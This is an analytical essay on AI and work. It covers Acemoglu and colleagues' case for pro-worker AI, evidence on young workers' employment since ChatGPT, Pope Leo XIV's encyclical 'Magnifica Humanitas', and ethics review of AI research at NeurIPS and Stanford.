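In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) use the model to explain why two centuries of automation haven't driven labour's share of income to zero. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers were in occupational specialties that didn't exist in 1940. But new tasks don't always go to the people who lost the old ones. After 1980, automation mostly displaced factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work was in professional and managerial jobs that often required a degree. Labour's share of the value produced in American manufacturing fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016.

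### What makes a tool pro-worker

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise must be both useful and scarce to earn high pay. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but the guards earn about $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000, because almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard within days. A tool that let anyone do a controller's job would therefore lower controllers' wages, even though it made the work easier.

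Electricians illustrate most of the distinctions. An electric cable stripper makes them faster, as does a better model of it, but either could lower their pay if the price of the work fell far enough. A robot that installs cable replaces them. Fibre-optic networks gave them new and difficult work. Acemoglu and colleagues add a category for tools that let less expert people do an expert's task, such as the device that measures blood oxygen through a finger. It helps medical technicians but may hurt the people who used to draw and analyse the blood. The economists classify only technologies that create new expert tasks as unambiguously pro-worker.

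Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics, who earn a median of $79,000 in the United States. The first guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair, so airlines no longer need to pay for training and experience. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose rare faults, but it also lets beginners compete with veterans. The third prepares mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with almost no workers to displace. Only the third is clearly pro-worker, and they admit that such cases may be rare.

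Their real examples fit the definition less well. On a Chinese delivery platform, couriers with impaired hearing got worse reviews because they had to telephone customers to get into buildings. In 2024 the platform added a tool that converts speech to text and back. The couriers caught up with their colleagues, then overtook them, probably because they had more experience. This is an excellent use of AI, but the couriers deliver the same meals as before, so the tool looks more like help with an existing task than a new one. The economist Joshua Gans has a point when he complains in *WTF is pro worker AI* that he doesn't know what the term means. He would rather judge technologies by whether they raise welfare and make income and wealth more equal.

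### The Turing trap

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed to test a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that too many researchers have since made imitating humans their aim. As machines become better substitutes for people, workers lose bargaining power and depend more on whoever controls the machines. The trap is that people without power then have no way to improve their position.

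This is his answer to anyone who would automate everything and share the proceeds. In the small economy, the machine owners could give $50 of their extra $150 to the workers. Each worker would then receive $60 in wages and transfers, as before, and the owners would still be $100 better off. But the owners could stop paying next year, and workers whom nobody needed could do little about it. The argument is persuasive, though it depends on politics, since pensioners no longer work but still defend their pensions quite successfully by voting.

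Brynjolfsson also argues that imitation produces less value. In his example, if an inventor had automated all work in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but still only clay pots, horse-drawn carts and bloodletting. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods. The example supports his argument about machines that only repeat what people already do. It is weaker against AI that can also do research, since a machine that replaced Greek inventors as well as potters might have developed better medicine.

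*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the distinction between automation and augmentation vague and poorly tested. One of Brynjolfsson's examples of augmentation is Amazon, which reinvented the bookshop instead of giving it robot cashiers, but a bookseller whose shop closed might not call that augmentation. The paper also asks why people object to the automation of office work when they often accepted it in factories, and it blames an economic system that concentrates the gains. The choice of technology still matters even if that is right, since the two inventions in the table produced wages of $55 and $70 under the same owners and rules.

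### Why markets may choose badly

If pro-worker tools are so useful, companies should already be buying them. The economists give several reasons why they may not.

One part of the proposal concerns tax. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%, but software and equipment at only about 5% after the 2017 tax reform, down from about 10% earlier in the decade. Suppose a worker can do a job for $100 before tax and a machine can do it for $110. With a 30% tax on labour and a 5% tax on machines, the worker costs the firm $130 and the machine costs $115.50, so the firm chooses the machine even though the machine uses $10 more of society's resources. The estimate is old, and Congress has since changed the rules for writing off equipment. Low taxes on equipment also encourage investment, which can raise wages,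 so equal rates aren't necessarily best.

Firms may also automate to gain bargaining power. Suppose a factory produces $100 of goods an hour, of which skilled workers receive $60 and the owners $40. If a machine reduced production to $95 but let the owners hire unskilled workers for $45, the owners would keep $50. They would buy the machine even though it made the factory less productive. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks in which workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

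Imitating human abilities is also convenient. Brynjolfsson notes that a professor who asks students to reproduce a human ability knows that the task is possible and useful, which nobody knows about a task that no person or machine has ever done. A manager can replace one step in a process with a machine and measure the savings without redesigning the rest. Neither has to pay for the harm to a town when many of its people lose their jobs.

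Acemoglu and colleagues add that AI companies have built their businesses around selling automation, and that the field treats AGI as its highest aim. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a similar argument for dropping AGI as a goal. But the claim that companies build too little pro-worker AI rests on what Acemoglu and colleagues call anecdotal evidence, since no authoritative estimates exist. In the Hamilton Project version of their paper, they write that market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment". In the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they write only that these failures "may lead to underinvestment", which seems the better wording.

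### Employment since ChatGPT

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), which they updated in August. They used records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time American employees a month, in firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do and divided them into five groups.

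They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap. The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Base pay hardly changed.

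Anthropic classifies requests to its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the AI. Where the share of handed-over tasks was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. Collaborative use had no clear effect on young workers and was associated with a gain of about 2 points for workers aged 41 to 49. These findings are the most relevant to the task model and roughly match its predictions, although requests to one company's AI are an imperfect guide to what employers do.

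Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, and its size depends heavily on how one treats education. For young workers, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is 18 points in firms observed since 2018, but 9 points after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. In firms observed since 2021, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 could be due to chance. The smaller figures are better if something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

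The ADP firms are also unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in their records but only 2 in a large national survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources do agree closely for professional, information and financial services. The 19% figure is therefore a poor estimate for the country as a whole, but it may be a fair one for office-based industries such as these.

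The Harvard economist David Deming blames remote work for the fall in junior hiring, which he says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) began about six months before ChatGPT appeared. OPB also reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies are less likely to hire new graduates into jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI didn't explain the rise in graduates' unemployment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work, however, their 18-point gap shrank only to 15. They also found that exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others early in the pandemic and have since lost about 30, so part of the fall only reversed the earlier gain. But these occupations had returned to their old level by November 2022, and the decline continued for more than three years. Deming's explanation seems to fit the start of the decline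 better than its length. According to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026), the Stanford researchers acknowledged in a February follow-up that AI's own effects may have begun only in 2024.

Unemployment figures are more mixed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites New York Fed data that put unemployment among recent American graduates at 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026, with 42% in jobs that don't normally need a degree. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on workers, notes that unemployment has also risen for young people without degrees, and concludes that AI probably isn't the cause. That doesn't quite follow, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find a gap among young workers in occupations with few graduates. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the share of unemployed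 people who come from exposed occupations isn't rising. But this method would largely miss a fall in entry-level hiring, because graduates who have never had a job don't come from any occupation.

### Taxes, public money and a voice for workers

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine kinds of measure. One is a tax change that would make hiring and training a worker cost the same, at the margin, as buying equipment and software.

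Public money could do more in health care and education, which make up about 18% and 6% of the American economy. Government insurance pays for 43% of health spending, so it could, for example, reimburse care by nurse practitioners who use AI to do work once reserved for doctors. A 2009 law set a precedent by offering hospitals payments to adopt electronic records and threatening penalties if they didn't. The share of hospitals with electronic records then rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade.

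The federal government also spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. Acemoglu and colleagues want some of this money to go to studying how people and AI can work together, because some combinations perform worse than the person or the AI would alone. A funder could turn this into a specific goal by requiring that a nurse using an AI tool make fewer errors than either the nurse or the tool would alone. This ethics-first goal would be easy to measure and more useful to a laboratory than an instruction to be pro-worker.

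Acemoglu and colleagues want workers to have a say through unions and other organisations, and suggest that safety rules could limit untested AI and intrusive surveillance. They also want workers to have some ownership of their expertise, since companies now train AI on the recorded work of employees it may replace. Their other proposals include stricter competition policy and looser licensing rules that would legally allow a nurse with better tools to do more.

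### Prediction, general models and the cost of delay

*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, objects, much as Andreessen does, that planners can't foresee what a technology will do to jobs. Ride-hailing apps, for example, made knowledge of a city's streets much less valuable, and drivers' average earnings fell from 67% of the national average in 2000 to 55% in 2018. But the apps also opened the job to a very large number of people who preferred it to their alternatives. If an official had classified the apps as anti-worker, that would have been true for the existing drivers but not for many of the new ones.

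This is a good argument against a government office that approves or rejects individual tools, but a weak one against equal taxes, which require no forecast about any tool. The present tax code already favours one direction, and nobody chose that direction by predicting which machines would help workers. The argument has some force against research grants, because a funder has to guess which approaches will work, but can back several and test them.

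Another difficulty is that the same model can support a worker or replace one. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an AI assistant that guides cleaners with disabilities through their tasks and checks the results. They guess that its technology differs little from that of the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They also admit that an employer might one day find it more profitable to use the assistant the way Amazon uses its app. Rules about use, such as limits on surveillance, would therefore probably protect workers better than rules about models. This makes the proposal less of a research goal than it first appears, though research on how people and AI work together would still need funding.

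Slowing automation also has drawbacks. In the small economy, a government that blocked the automating invention would save each worker $5 and cost the economy $100 of output. Self-driving taxis may be safer and cheaper for everyone except the drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues accept this. They say that automation is not inherently undesirable, and they want a better balance instead of a halt. Where the gains are large, automating and compensating those who lose out would usually be better, provided the compensation lasts. Brynjolfsson's argument about bargaining power is a reason to write that compensation into law while workers are still needed.

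All these remedies assume that people will remain better than machines at some new tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues think AGI is distant and that it would be foolish to plan as if it were certain. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, there is plenty of time for new tasks to raise wages. If strong AGI arrives in the 2030s, as the *AI 2027* forecasters expect, machines will do the new tasks too. Tools that help nurses would still be worth building for the years before that, but they wouldn't protect nurses' wages afterwards. Workers would then depend for income on owning some of the machines or on taxes paid by the people who do.

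## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI

Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* (Latin for "magnificent humanity"), his encyclical on AI, on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican published it ten days later. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum* (1891), Pope Leo XIII's letter on capital and labour. In that letter, Leo XIII defended private property, but also workers' right to form associations and to earn enough to live on.

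Both letters are encyclicals, in which a pope sets out the Church's teaching on a subject, usually for bishops or for Catholics in general. Catholics are supposed to take an encyclical very seriously, though not everything in it is necessarily infallible. Leo XIV's letter is his first encyclical. It has 42,000 words in five chapters, according to Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, “Magnifica Humanitas”* (2026).

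Leo warns that "new forms of dehumanisation" could overshadow human dignity, as LaPresse (2026) reports. He thinks humanity faces a decisive choice, and he compares one option to building a new Tower of Babel. In the Book of Genesis, people build that tower to reach heaven and make a name for themselves, until God confuses their language. Despite this dark comparison, Leo's position lies between optimism and pessimism because he thinks people can still choose.

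### Why technology isn't neutral

Leo says technology isn't evil in itself but isn't neutral either, because it takes on the character of the people who design, fund, regulate and use it. Judging an AI system therefore requires looking at those people's choices as well as the system itself.

Part of this is uncontroversial, since even someone who thinks tools are neutral will agree that a kitchen knife does good or harm depending on who holds it. The claim about design and funding is stronger. Suppose the police want a program that finds missing children in street-camera footage. One version searches for a single face and deletes everything else. Another identifies every passer-by and stores their movements, because an investor hopes to sell the records. Both would find the child, but the second also gives the police a surveillance system, even before any officer misuses it.

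Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it. Leo spreads responsibility more widely, so a laboratory can't excuse itself by blaming its customers. But each group can still blame the others. If an investor wanted the records, an engineer designed the database, a ministry allowed it and an officer searched it, all four are answerable to a person the police wrongly followed, but his principle gives no way to divide the blame among them.

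### Dignity and the common good

Leo judges these choices by whether they respect human dignity and serve the common good. In Catholic teaching, dignity is a worth that every person has equally and can't lose, whatever their abilities. The common good is the set of social conditions that let people flourish, individually and in groups. It isn't a sum of benefits, so a large gain for most people doesn't make up for excluding a few.

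In a hypothetical example, a welfare office uses AI to detect fraud, which saves $50 million a year but wrongly cuts off 500 families. If each family loses $20,000, the harm comes to $10 million, and an official who adds up gains and losses will call the system a success. The system still fails the dignity test, because the office treats those families as an acceptable error rate and gives them no way to appeal.

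The office would do better to keep the AI and pay people to hear appeals than to scrap the system. If human clerks used to cut off 800 families a year by mistake, going back to them would wrong 300 more. Even if the hearings cost $15 million, the office would save $35 million. This is how an ethics-first goal is supposed to work, with the office saving what it can within the limits set by dignity.

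The test is less useful when people endorse the same value but disagree about what it means. For example, campaigners for and against assisted dying both appeal to dignity, so a company designing an AI adviser for terminally ill patients couldn't decide what the adviser should tell them by promising to respect dignity.

### Morality set by a few people

Leo argues that a developer's promise of a more moral AI is no solution if a few people decide what the morality is.

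This differs from asking for aligned systems. If alignment means that a system does what its makers intend, solving it completely would strengthen Leo's objection, because every user would then get a system that faithfully reflects its makers' values. Alignment can also mean that a system does what is good, but someone still has to decide what is good.

Suppose 100 million people a year ask the same chatbot whether to move an ageing parent into a care home. The developer has trained it to give extra weight to the asker's freedom, which is a respectable value. If this changes 1% of these decisions, one company has changed where a million parents live. A newspaper columnist with the same opinion would influence far fewer people, and her readers could easily find another who disagreed.

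Leo's claim about neutrality limits his objection. A company that declined to give its chatbot any values would still pass some on, through the texts it chose for training and the answers it rewarded. The objection is therefore a good reason to let more people help choose an AI's morality, but it can't be a reason to build AI without any.

Anthropic, which writes a "constitution" of principles for its Claude models, tried this on a small scale in 2023. Together with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles, then trained an experimental model on the results. The participants were a much wider group than the company's staff, but they all came from one country, and Anthropic still decided how to use their answers.

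Wider participation can also conflict with dignity. If 90% of voters wanted a system that humiliated a minority, Leo would have to reject the result. His two demands are compatible only if there are some limits that no vote can override, much as a constitution protects rights from majorities. But someone has to set those limits, which raises the original problem again on a smaller scale.

The Catholic Church is also an odd advocate for wide participation, since a pope and his bishops set its moral teaching for more than a billion people. This criticism has some force, but Leo publishes his reasons, and a Catholic who finds them weak can argue with them or leave. Chatbot users, by contrast, seldom know which values shaped an answer. Companies reduce that difference when they publish their models' principles, though few users will read those documents.

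### Moral demands and policy proposals

The encyclical contains requests about research and development, data ownership, work, independent oversight and weapons. A person can share Leo's view of dignity and still think that a particular law would backfire, because choosing a policy also depends on facts about what works. The table therefore applies the dignity test to each subject and separately lists what a government would still have to decide.

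| Subject | Moral demand that follows from the test | What a policy has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Research should serve the people it affects as well as those who pay for it | Which projects get public money, and who reviews them |
| Ownership of data | Nobody should treat people merely as raw material for a product | Whether individuals, companies or public bodies own the data |
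| Work | A worker is more than a cost | Taxes, training and limits on surveillance |
| Independent oversight | People with power over others should answer to someone | Who appoints and pays the inspectors, and what they may see |
| Weapons | A human being must answer for a decision to kill | A ban, or human approval of each attack |

Whether the moral demand has any effect can depend on what is in the right-hand column. Suppose a government gives individuals ownership of their data, and a company offers 100 million people $5 each. Most accept, because one person's records are worth little alone, and the company gets nearly all the data for less than $500 million. The largest AI companies could easily afford that, and they would have about as much power as before. A public trust that bargained on everyone's behalf could ask for more or refuse, although politicians might then be tempted to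 use the data themselves.

Human approval of attacks has a similar weakness. If software proposes 60 targets an hour to one officer, he has a minute for each and will probably approve nearly all of them. To make him responsible in practice, a government would also have to limit the number of targets or ban such weapons.

The economists are concerned with wages and bargaining power, but Catholic teaching also values work as a way for people to develop their abilities and contribute to the lives of others. Lasting payments from the owners of machines could in principle replace lost income, but they wouldn't replace these other benefits. How much this matters probably depends on the job. A teacher may lose far more than her salary, while someone who has spent 20 years checking invoices may be glad to stop.

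### The Vatican's note of 2025

Some of these ideas already appear in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican note on the relationship between artificial and human intelligence. The Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education issued it with the approval of Pope Francis, Leo's predecessor. The ethicist Alexander Filipović describes it as a summary of what popes and Vatican authorities had said about AI over several years. Much of it is about what human beings are, as the American Catholic magazine Commonweal points out, though news coverage focused on its call for regulation.

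According to the note, human intelligence is part of how God created people in his image, and AI can imitate only some of it. LaPresse (2025) quotes its claims that AI's computational abilities are "only a fraction" of what the mind can do, and that AI can't replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships. As a forecast of which tasks AI can do, the first claim looks weaker after the mathematical results of 2026. The claim about relationships is harder to refute, because even if a chatbot comforted someone perfectly, a Catholic could still deny that it was a being that could care.

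The Italian news agency 9colonne reports the practical conclusion that AI should only complement human intelligence and shouldn't replace human interactions. It can be hard to tell whether a machine is complementing human company or replacing it. Suppose one nurse looks after 40 residents of a nursing home at night, and the managers buy a device that talks to people who can't sleep. If they keep the nurse, the device gives some comfort to residents who would have lain awake in silence. If they later replace her with an alarm button, the same device has replaced human company. The managers could turn the principle into a limit that families can check, such as requiring that residents' hours of human contact not fall after the purchase.

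The Vatican also wanted people to judge individual uses of AI in context, since people can't always predict their effects at the start. As the effects become clearer, people should respond at every level of society according to subsidiarity, the principle that the most local body able to handle a problem should do so. This answer to the Collingridge dilemma is sensible for a school choosing software, which can try a program for a term and drop it. It is less helpful with a frontier model that could cause an irreversible disaster. No school or city can handle that risk, so under subsidiarity it would fall to governments acting together.

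The two documents differ most in authority. A commentary on the encyclical, also called *Magnifica Humanitas*, credits the note with laying the ethical groundwork, including a warning against lethal autonomous weapons. It argues that Leo then gave the subject the full authority of Catholic social teaching, the tradition that began with *Rerum Novarum*. That authority makes the argument harder for a Catholic engineer to ignore, but everyone else can judge it only by its reasons.

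### Between anti-modernism and techno-optimism

Popes usually leave it to cardinals to present an encyclical, but Leo presented this one himself. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended. His company is one of the few that decide how the leading AI systems behave, so the encyclical's objection to a few people setting morality applies directly to it. Attending didn't commit Anthropic to anything and was good publicity, but it also put Leo in the same room as someone who can change how a leading model is trained.

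Some readers have described the encyclical as a path between anti-modernism and techno-optimism. Catholic anti-modernism goes back at least to 1864, when Pius IX condemned the idea that a pope should reconcile himself with "progress, liberalism and modern civilization". Leo differs sharply from that tradition in saying that technology isn't evil in itself. He also differs sharply from Andreessen, who trusts growth to solve people's problems. His view is closest to Danaher's modest techno-optimism, in which technology can make things better if people act well.

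Leo's dignity test applies whether superintelligence is five years away or impossible, so his position isn't a moderate forecast, and he doesn't need to settle the dispute between Pinker and Alexander. For the same reason, the test is little help in deciding how fast to develop AI. Patients who would die waiting for a cure and people who would die in a catastrophe all have dignity. A government choosing between a 5% risk of catastrophe now and a 2% risk after ten years of delay needs a way to compare the two groups, which respect for both doesn't provide.

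### Religious premises

Leo writes that humanity is "revealed in its fullness in Christ", which most people don't believe. If his argument depended entirely on that belief, they would have no reason to accept it. John XXIII faced the same problem in 1963, and he addressed *Pacem in Terris*, his encyclical on peace, to "all men of good will" as well as to Catholics.

One way to test the criticism is to remove the religious premise, and most of the practical conclusions still hold without it. The philosopher Immanuel Kant argued from reason that people must never treat one another merely as means, which would be enough to justify giving the 500 families an appeal. Anyone who distrusts unchecked power can support independent oversight, even without accepting Kant's principle.

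The religious premise is harder to replace in an explanation of why people matter equally. Someone who bases human worth on intelligence has to accept that a superintelligence would be worth more than any person, and that a gifted adult is worth more than a baby. Leo can say that human worth stays the same however capable machines become. Secular philosophers can avoid the problem too, for example by basing moral worth on the capacity to suffer, but then any machine that could suffer would also have moral worth. The criticism therefore succeeds against the Vatican's position that nobody should regard AI as a person, which depends much more on its religious view of human beings than its position on oversight does.

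### A letter without penalties

Leo XIV can't fine a company or inspect a data centre. The Asilomar principles weren't enforceable either, and companies kept racing. But the history of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical, suggests that a moral demand can have an effect if somebody with legal power takes it up. Leo XIII wanted wages high enough to support a worker in "frugal comfort", in one English translation, but he gave no figure. In 1907 H. B. Higgins, an Australian judge who wasn't a Catholic, had to decide on a fair and reasonable wage at a harvesting-machine factory. He used the same phrase and set the minimum at seven shillings a day for an unskilled labourer with a family. The High Court struck down the underlying law the next year, but Higgins's standard influenced Australian wages for decades.

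The shared phrase doesn't prove that Higgins took the idea from the encyclical, and unions and politicians were pressing for better wages anyway. The case came 16 years after *Rerum Novarum*, and a similar delay would put the first binding rule based on *Magnifica Humanitas* in 2042. Researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by that year.

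The Church could act sooner as a customer. Catholic hospitals treat about one in seven American hospital patients, and they could refuse to buy any AI system whose supplier sells patients' records or that leaves no doctor responsible for a diagnosis. A supplier that broke a contract with these terms would lose money. This wouldn't work for weapons, because the Church doesn't buy them.

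## Ethics review of AI research at NeurIPS and Stanford

Unlike Pope Leo, some research institutions can withhold things that AI researchers need, such as publication or a grant. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS and Stanford University have both used this power to make researchers consider the harm their work might do, NeurIPS after the research is finished and Stanford before it starts.

American universities already have institutional review boards, which approve research on human subjects. But as Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* points out, federal rules bar these boards from considering the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. A board will check that volunteers in a face-recognition study consented, but not whether a police state could use the results. It may not review the project if the researchers only wrote an algorithm.

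### The broader-impact statements of 2020

In 2018 Brent Hecht and other computer scientists proposed filling this gap through peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication. They wanted authors to disclose the possible harms of their work as well as the benefits, partly so that others would look for ways to reduce the harms.

In 2020, NeurIPS required every author to include a statement of the work's "broader impact", covering both positive and negative outcomes. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and authors could write that it didn't apply if their paper was very theoretical. Technical reviewers could flag a paper for a separate group of ethics experts. The instructions conflicted on how much the statement mattered. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*,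 note that one page of the instructions ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, while another warned that reviewers might reject papers on ethical grounds.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, with a median of 138. About 10% of papers effectively opted out (25% in theory and 2% in applications). Positive words appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement and negative words 3.6 times. This measure is crude, as Ashurst and colleagues admit, because an author who mentions a use in health care probably means it as a benefit, even without using a positive word.

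Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 of the statements and grouped their contents by theme. The most common theme was efficiency, in 30% of statements, followed by bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Only 10% discussed the environment and 6% jobs. Many authors treated efficiency as good in itself and didn't explain whom it would help. Some claimed that their work had no negative effects, and others listed benefits and then added a sentence about possible military use. A few statements were much more specific. One team had built a system to plan the visits of community health workers and admitted that the system might encourage automated calls that would replace those workers.

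The requirement probably changed what people wrote. Of the 100 older, highly cited papers that Birhane and colleagues studied, 98 didn't mention negative effects. In 2020, 80% of the NeurIPS statements contained at least one word for something negative. The two studies measured different things, but the gap is too large to come only from the difference in method.

There is less reason to think the requirement changed the research. In a small survey of 50 researchers that both studies cite, most had spent less than two hours on the statement, and only 16% had asked anyone outside for help. Even the best statements came late in the research. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on those questions. But OpenAI had already trained the model, so the statement could affect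 how people used GPT-3 but not whether OpenAI built it.

### The checklist and the ethics reviewers

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021, after authors asked for more guidance and more flexibility. It introduced a checklist that covers both ethics and scientific practice, such as whether others can reproduce the results. One item in 2021 was whether the authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society.

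The 2025 conference kept the checklist and the ethics reviewers, and the 2026 rules are similar. The 2026 handbook makes the checklist compulsory but doesn't require a section on broader impacts (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors can discuss possible harm anywhere in the paper, though in the main text this discussion must now share nine pages with the results. Answering "no" to an item is usually not a reason to reject a paper, and reviewers should reward authors who are open about harm. This is sensible, because authors who expected a penalty for honesty would hide the risks.

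NeurIPS also has a code of ethics, most of which lists things to consider or disclose. But one rule bars any research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. Because this rule limits the goal itself, it gives researchers who know about it and want to publish at NeurIPS a reason to choose a different project.

If a reviewer thinks a paper may violate the code, volunteer ethics reviewers examine it and suggest changes. NeurIPS (2026) asks each volunteer to review up to five papers, mainly between 6 and 20 July. The volunteers can't reject a paper, but the programme committee can. It does so only in rare cases of gross violation, and in past cases it gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to resubmit.

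NeurIPS could hardly give every paper an ethics review. It received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025, so two ethics reviews per paper would have taken over 8,000 volunteers reading five papers each. But relying on technical reviewers to flag ethical problems means some may be missed. If a paper has four reviewers and each has a 25% chance of noticing a problem, there is a 32% chance that all four will miss it.

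### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

At Stanford, researchers can't receive money from participating grant programmes until they have been through the Ethics and Society Review (ESR). Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year of the procedure, which they designed and ran with the university's institute for AI research. It works as follows:

1. Applicants attach a statement to their proposal. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to other countries, then explain which principles would reduce those risks and how the research design follows them.
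2. The grant programme judges the proposals on merit and passes on only the ones it wants to fund.
3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal, one from the same broad field and one from another. They score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments.
4. The panel discusses the most worrying proposals and decides which applicants must reply.
5. Those applicants answer the comments, often by promising specific changes, until the panel is satisfied.
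6. The panel makes its recommendation, and the programme, which keeps the final decision, releases the money.

The second half of the statement requires applicants to link each risk to a design decision, because early applicants, like some NeurIPS authors, tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. This requirement makes vague statements harder to write and easier for the panel to spot.

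In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals (29%), which together made up 39% of the total. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one panel member had wanted to veto several. The lack of rejections could mean that applicants fixed the problems or that the panel was too lenient.

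Some of the fixes were modest. One team wanted to build a sensor that detects stress at work. An oppressive employer could use it to monitor staff. After two rounds of comments, the team promised to explain the importance of the sensor's privacy features in every paper it published. That might influence other engineers, but it wouldn't stop an employer from buying a version without those features.

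### How much the review changed

In a survey after the first year, 58% of the researchers who responded said the ethics review process had influenced the design of their project. Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. The percentages fit 15 people out of 26. Another 12 projects didn't respond. If one researcher from each had answered, the share would have been between 39% (if none reported any influence) and 71% (if all did).

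Follow-up interviews suggest a smaller effect so far. Of 16 researchers, four named a concrete change they had made, and two of those changes were significant. One team working on buildings and well-being considered making privacy its main research question. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work later. Five reported no change, and one couldn't make any because the data had already been collected.

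These are all self-reports, and Bernstein and colleagues point out that they didn't measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand. Some people had applied because they liked the idea of the review. A better test would be to show outside judges unlabelled versions of each research plan from before and after the review and ask which was safer. The best evidence from the first year that doesn't depend on the researchers' own judgement is that the panel raised an ethical issue the applicants hadn't mentioned on 26 of the 35 seed proposals.

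The review has since grown to cover more than 160 proposals, over 250 researchers and $67 million in grants, according to Stanford HAI's (2024) submission to the US National Science Foundation. Bias came up in 80% of HAI's projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequality in 60% and loss of privacy in 45%. These percentages measure how often people raised each risk, not how many projects changed as a result.

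A more informative example from the submission is a team that wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While writing its statement, the team realised that the same tool could help somebody design a poison. It promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor who used it. The panel wanted stronger measures, so the researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and found the existing guidance inadequate. They went back to the panel voluntarily, and the ESR began developing a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine. The review led to work that outsiders can examine, although a framework doesn't remove the risk of misuse.

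### One proposal through both procedures

In a hypothetical example, a Stanford team asks for $75,000 to predict which first-year students will drop out, so that advisers can call them. The team plans to use grades and Wi-Fi records of where students spend their time, and to judge the model by its accuracy.

In its statement, the team mentions privacy and promises to store the data securely. The panel points out that students can't refuse to take part, and worries that a university might use the predictions to push weak students out. In 2016 the president of Mount St. Mary's University in Maryland resigned after the student newspaper reported a similar plan. He had wanted to use a survey to identify struggling new students, who could then leave before the university had to count them in its retention figures.

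The panel then asks whether accuracy is the right target. Suppose advisers can make 500 calls. The 500 students at highest risk have an 80% chance of dropping out, mostly because they've run out of money, and a call lowers that chance only to 78%. Another 500 have a 40% chance, and a call lowers it to 28%. Advisers who relied on a perfectly accurate model of risk would call the first group and prevent 10 dropouts, when calling the second would prevent 60.

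The team therefore changes its goal from predicting dropouts to preventing them. To learn which students the calls help, it has to choose at random who gets one in the first year, which it can arrange only before the study starts. The panel also objects to the new goal because advisers would ignore the students most likely to drop out, many of them poor. A real panel raised a similar concern about an AI tutor that might learn to concentrate on the students who were easiest to retain. The team agrees to reserve 100 of the 500 calls for the highest-risk group, which lowers the expected number of prevented dropouts from 60 to 50. It also asks the university to offer that group emergency grants, leaves out the Wi-Fi records, and lets students opt out.

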